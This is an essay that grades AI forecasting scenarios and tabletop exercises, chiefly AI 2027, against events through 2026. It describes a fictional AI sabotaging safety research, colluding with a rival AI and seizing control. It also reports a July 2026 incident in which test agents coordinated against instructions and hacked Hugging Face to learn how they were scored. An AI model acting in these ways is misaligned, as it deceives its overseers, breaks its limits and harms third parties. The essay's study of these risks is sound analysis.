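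- **September 2027:** A new system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work.
- **October 2027:** A whistleblower leaks the warning to the press.

A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and humanity loses control and dies. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can read, pools the computing power of other American companies, and keeps control.

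The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in *Footnotes* to the scenario that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. They recommend neither ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *About* page describes a version in which eight to 14 people play for four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs escalate to a world war. *AI 2027* reports that the exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are about such things.

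But the exercise begins in April 2027, when the superhuman programmer has already been built and China has already stolen a copy. It starts then because that was the last point at which the forecast felt anywhere near robust to its authors. The forecast's claims for 2025 and 2026 rest largely on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Events so far have therefore mostly tested those trends, not the players' contributions, which concern months that haven't happened yet.

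### The scores

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. It estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Hit |
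| AI agents impress but often fail, and struggle to find users | Broadly true, though coding agents may have been more reliable | Hit |
| A score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Miss |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October | Late |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | The gap between top American companies was two months at most | Miss |

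The coding test shows that a poor forecast can look respectable. The best score was 72 per cent at the time of the prediction, and it rose by only 2.5 points, less than a fifth of the predicted 13.

The close race among American companies matters more for strategy. In the scenario, the committee can slow down OpenBrain in October 2027 and only has to worry about China. If several American companies are about equally advanced, a committee at one of them can't slow the country's progress by itself.

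At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would occur after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), at the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places in December 2027, would be delayed until the middle of 2029.

The 65 per cent figure is less reliable than it seems. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent. The authors also graded their own prose, and admitted that some of it was already true when they published it. In a reply posted at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that their very low mark for AI's effect on research speed mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting level, not slow progress since.

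Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Participants in a 2025 survey expected a score of 88 per cent on the coding test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. Their forecast for AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the 18 months to October 2026 than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. A scenario that predicted slightly faster progress than occurred therefore compares well with what most careful people expected.

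### Revisions and critics

The authors never thought that 2027 was more likely than not. It was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which each saw an even chance of AGI, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have revised their forecasts repeatedly since:

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Their median for a superhuman programmer moves back by about a year and a half |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming is 2029, and Eli Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
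| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Their forecasts become slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 |

The April change is in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For the last one, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such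 a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent.

In under a year, the verdict on the story changed from too fast to too slow. The first verdict averages many measures across the industry in 2025, while the second depends on one quantity at one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3, and at the bottom of that range the five-month lead would probably disappear. Awkwardly for its authors, the story has also outperformed the model they built to improve on it. They may have been right about 2027 for reasons they later abandoned, though they can't be sure they were right until the year is over.

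Critics have concentrated on the calculations. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model behind the dates assumed accelerating growth with little evidence, and that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match the model. The forecasters corrected the graph. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in using the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when it will automate programming. Nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be, or whether any finite length would be enough.

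FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models before publication and expected superhuman programmers to take longer because of bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives and government intervention. Its forecasters found the scenario far-fetched at the time. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

Two sceptics have bet against *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman programmer milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and gets $100 if he is right, so the bet makes financial sense only for someone who is at least 89 per cent sure.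 Judges will decide Kulveit's bet based on how things stand in April 2028.

Some people are still sceptical after the November revision. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, has a section on them. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is later than Kokotajlo's team expects but still soon.

An event has already cast doubt on one of the project's assumptions about politics. Its exercise starts in April 2027 partly because the authors thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone automated AI research. The American order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 came before that, in June 2026. The authors could argue that the order wasn't "major" because research could continue, but their story includes nothing like it that early.

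### Intelligence Rising and the race so far

Intelligence Rising's designers published no dates, so only the players' behavior in games up to July 2024 can be compared with real events.

| Common in the games | Companies and governments since | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race and poach researchers | Meta recruited from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025 with enormous pay offers | Yes |
| Governments back their companies | In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each | Yes |
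| States try to nationalise a company | No government has taken over a leading developer | No |
| Rivals steal research by hacking | American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking AI secrets for Chinese firms, as an insider | Partly |
| Governments regulate late | The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the United States suspended Fable 5 within days | Partly |
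| Agreements to slow down are rare and fragile | Several companies have weakened promises to pause, and no binding treaty exists | Yes |
| The losing side attacks the leader | No public sign of an attack meant to stop a rival's AI project | Too early |

Three of the seven match real events, two match in part, one has not happened, and the last belongs to a stage that the world hasn't reached. The matches are weak evidence of foresight because few people would have predicted otherwise. Technology companies, for example, were competing for researchers long before the game existed. The games also overlapped with some of the events, such as the American chip controls of October 2022, so players were partly drawing on current news.

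The patterns that don't fit are more useful to a planner. American players who wanted to control a company thought of nationalising it, which Congress or the courts could resist. With Fable 5, the real government instead used an existing power over one product. A facilitator could now add that move to the game and see whether company players behave more cautiously when a release can be stopped within a week. There seems to be no public record for testing some of the subtler patterns, such as the finding that American companies deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did.

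### Robot Insurgency and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, much as they do in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some agents found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had tasks they could not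 complete in the permitted way. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could pass without earning it.

| | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | AI agents that nobody controls | AI agents in a company's own test |
| Targets | Vehicles, robots, power and water | Computer systems of an AI company |
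| Harm in the opening attack | 26 deaths and disruption across the country | Intrusion and access to data |
| Goals | Unknown | Mostly visible in recorded reasoning: to pass a test |
| Spread | Worldwide, into factories | Fell sharply within days as agents' runs ended |
| Suspects | China, terrorists or AI | A known developer, with records |

The scenario matches what happened in the first row of the table but in little else. A government that had prepared only for robots and power stations would have found its plan of little use.

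Yet the exercise did better at foreseeing what people would need. RAND's players had prioritised analysing unfamiliar AI models quickly, which would depend on private companies. Wijk and colleagues did depend on OpenAI, as they had to work on its premises and could not run the main model themselves. Three people could not read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to do it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also behind about 5 per cent of the attackers, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

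The investigators also had a narrow brief, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact what it did not want to publish, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked an omission.

*AI 2027* also has a mixed record. Its co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI would scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, and the July attack fits that. *AI 2027* also imagined that copies of Agent-4 would not mind being shut down individually but would act to preserve the group. Some of the July agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, more than a year before anything similar happens in the story. But Agent-4 hides a long-term plan, whereas Wijk and colleagues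 describe agents trying to cheat in a test. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that a hostile AI would probably stay quietly in its data centre, because an escape might attract attention; the July agents attracted plenty of it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had studied such risks for years, but on the blog Planned Obsolescence she still called the event an "absolutely wild incident". She added that it might be the last major warning shot people get.

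### Objections to exercises as evidence

A vague enough scenario fits almost any event. "AI agents attack computer systems" would have matched the July break-in, but also a bank fraud or a sabotaged hospital. Publishing many scenarios also makes a match more likely. RAND had published nine by October 2025. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of loosely resembling something that happens in the next two years, the probability of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent. A newspaper would report the match and ignore the other scenarios, much as people remembered that Event 201 featured a coronavirus but forgot that the virus in the exercise spread to people from pigs.

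The remedy is to write down beforehand what would count as a wrong prediction. *AI 2027* largely did this, which is why its team can report that they were wrong about the coding test. They could still have someone else, ideally a critic, grade the qualitative claims.

Vividness is a subtler problem because it can mislead even people who know better. For a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The break was easier to believe when people had the invasion as a reason for it.

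Every month added to *AI 2027* makes the story more convincing but the whole sequence less probable. The theft in February, for example, makes the panic in August easier to believe. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note at the top, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that the exact date of AGI's arrival was unknown and that 2027 had only been the most likely year. A footnote had explained this from the beginning, but many readers evidently took the year in the title as a firm prediction.

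Finally, a game's results depend on its designers' choices. The AI Futures exercise always starts with a theft by China, so it provides no evidence of how likely a theft is. Other starting conditions can decide who wins. Someone who played two versions reported that humans easily kept control when the American government was competent and determined to pause AI, and that the AIs easily won when China had that role instead. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if the players were mostly working out the consequences of the starting conditions.

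A conditional result from a scenario exercise is still worth knowing if the organisers present it as conditional. For example, "If the United States leads a pause, it may succeed, and if China leads one alone, it may not" is a claim about leverage that a diplomat could dispute. Reporting how often humanity survived without stating such conditions is a mistake.

### Practice and gaps

Supporters usually reply that forecasting isn't the main purpose of exercises. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay on tabletop exercises, argues that they build "muscle memory" for making decisions under pressure and uncover blind spots. Both claims are plausible, but the support for them differs considerably.

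The best evidence on the value of scenario exercises as practice comes from outside this field. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 review and found that people who discussed their performance after a task or simulation did about 25 per cent better on average than those who didn't. But most of that research concerns work that people do repeatedly and where they learn fairly soon whether they did it well. A minister who plays through the arrival of AGI once, with an ending that a facilitator made up, gets neither the repetition nor the feedback. The AI Futures Project reports that many of its players found the exercise helpful to their thinking, but nobody appears to have shown that a player later made a better decision about AI because of a game.

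There is a stronger case that scenario exercises find gaps in preparedness than that they foresee events. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It had the wrong virus, but it found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country would run short of medical supplies. The organisers didn't need to guess the virus to find these gaps, since a shortage of masks is a problem in any pandemic that spreads through the air. The gaps remained after the exercise ended, and both problems appeared within months, during Covid-19.

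The need for rapid analysis that RAND's players identified is a smaller example, and it shows that a game isn't always necessary. METR had already published a list of questions for independent investigations of AI incidents, and six of the seven questions in the July inquiry closely resembled ones on that list. But METR and OpenAI didn't agree on terms until 29 July, more than two weeks after the period under investigation had ended, and the report came out four weeks later. Any AI company could shorten that delay by signing an agreement with an outside investigator now, and a two-hour rehearsal would probably show which data the investigator couldn't get.
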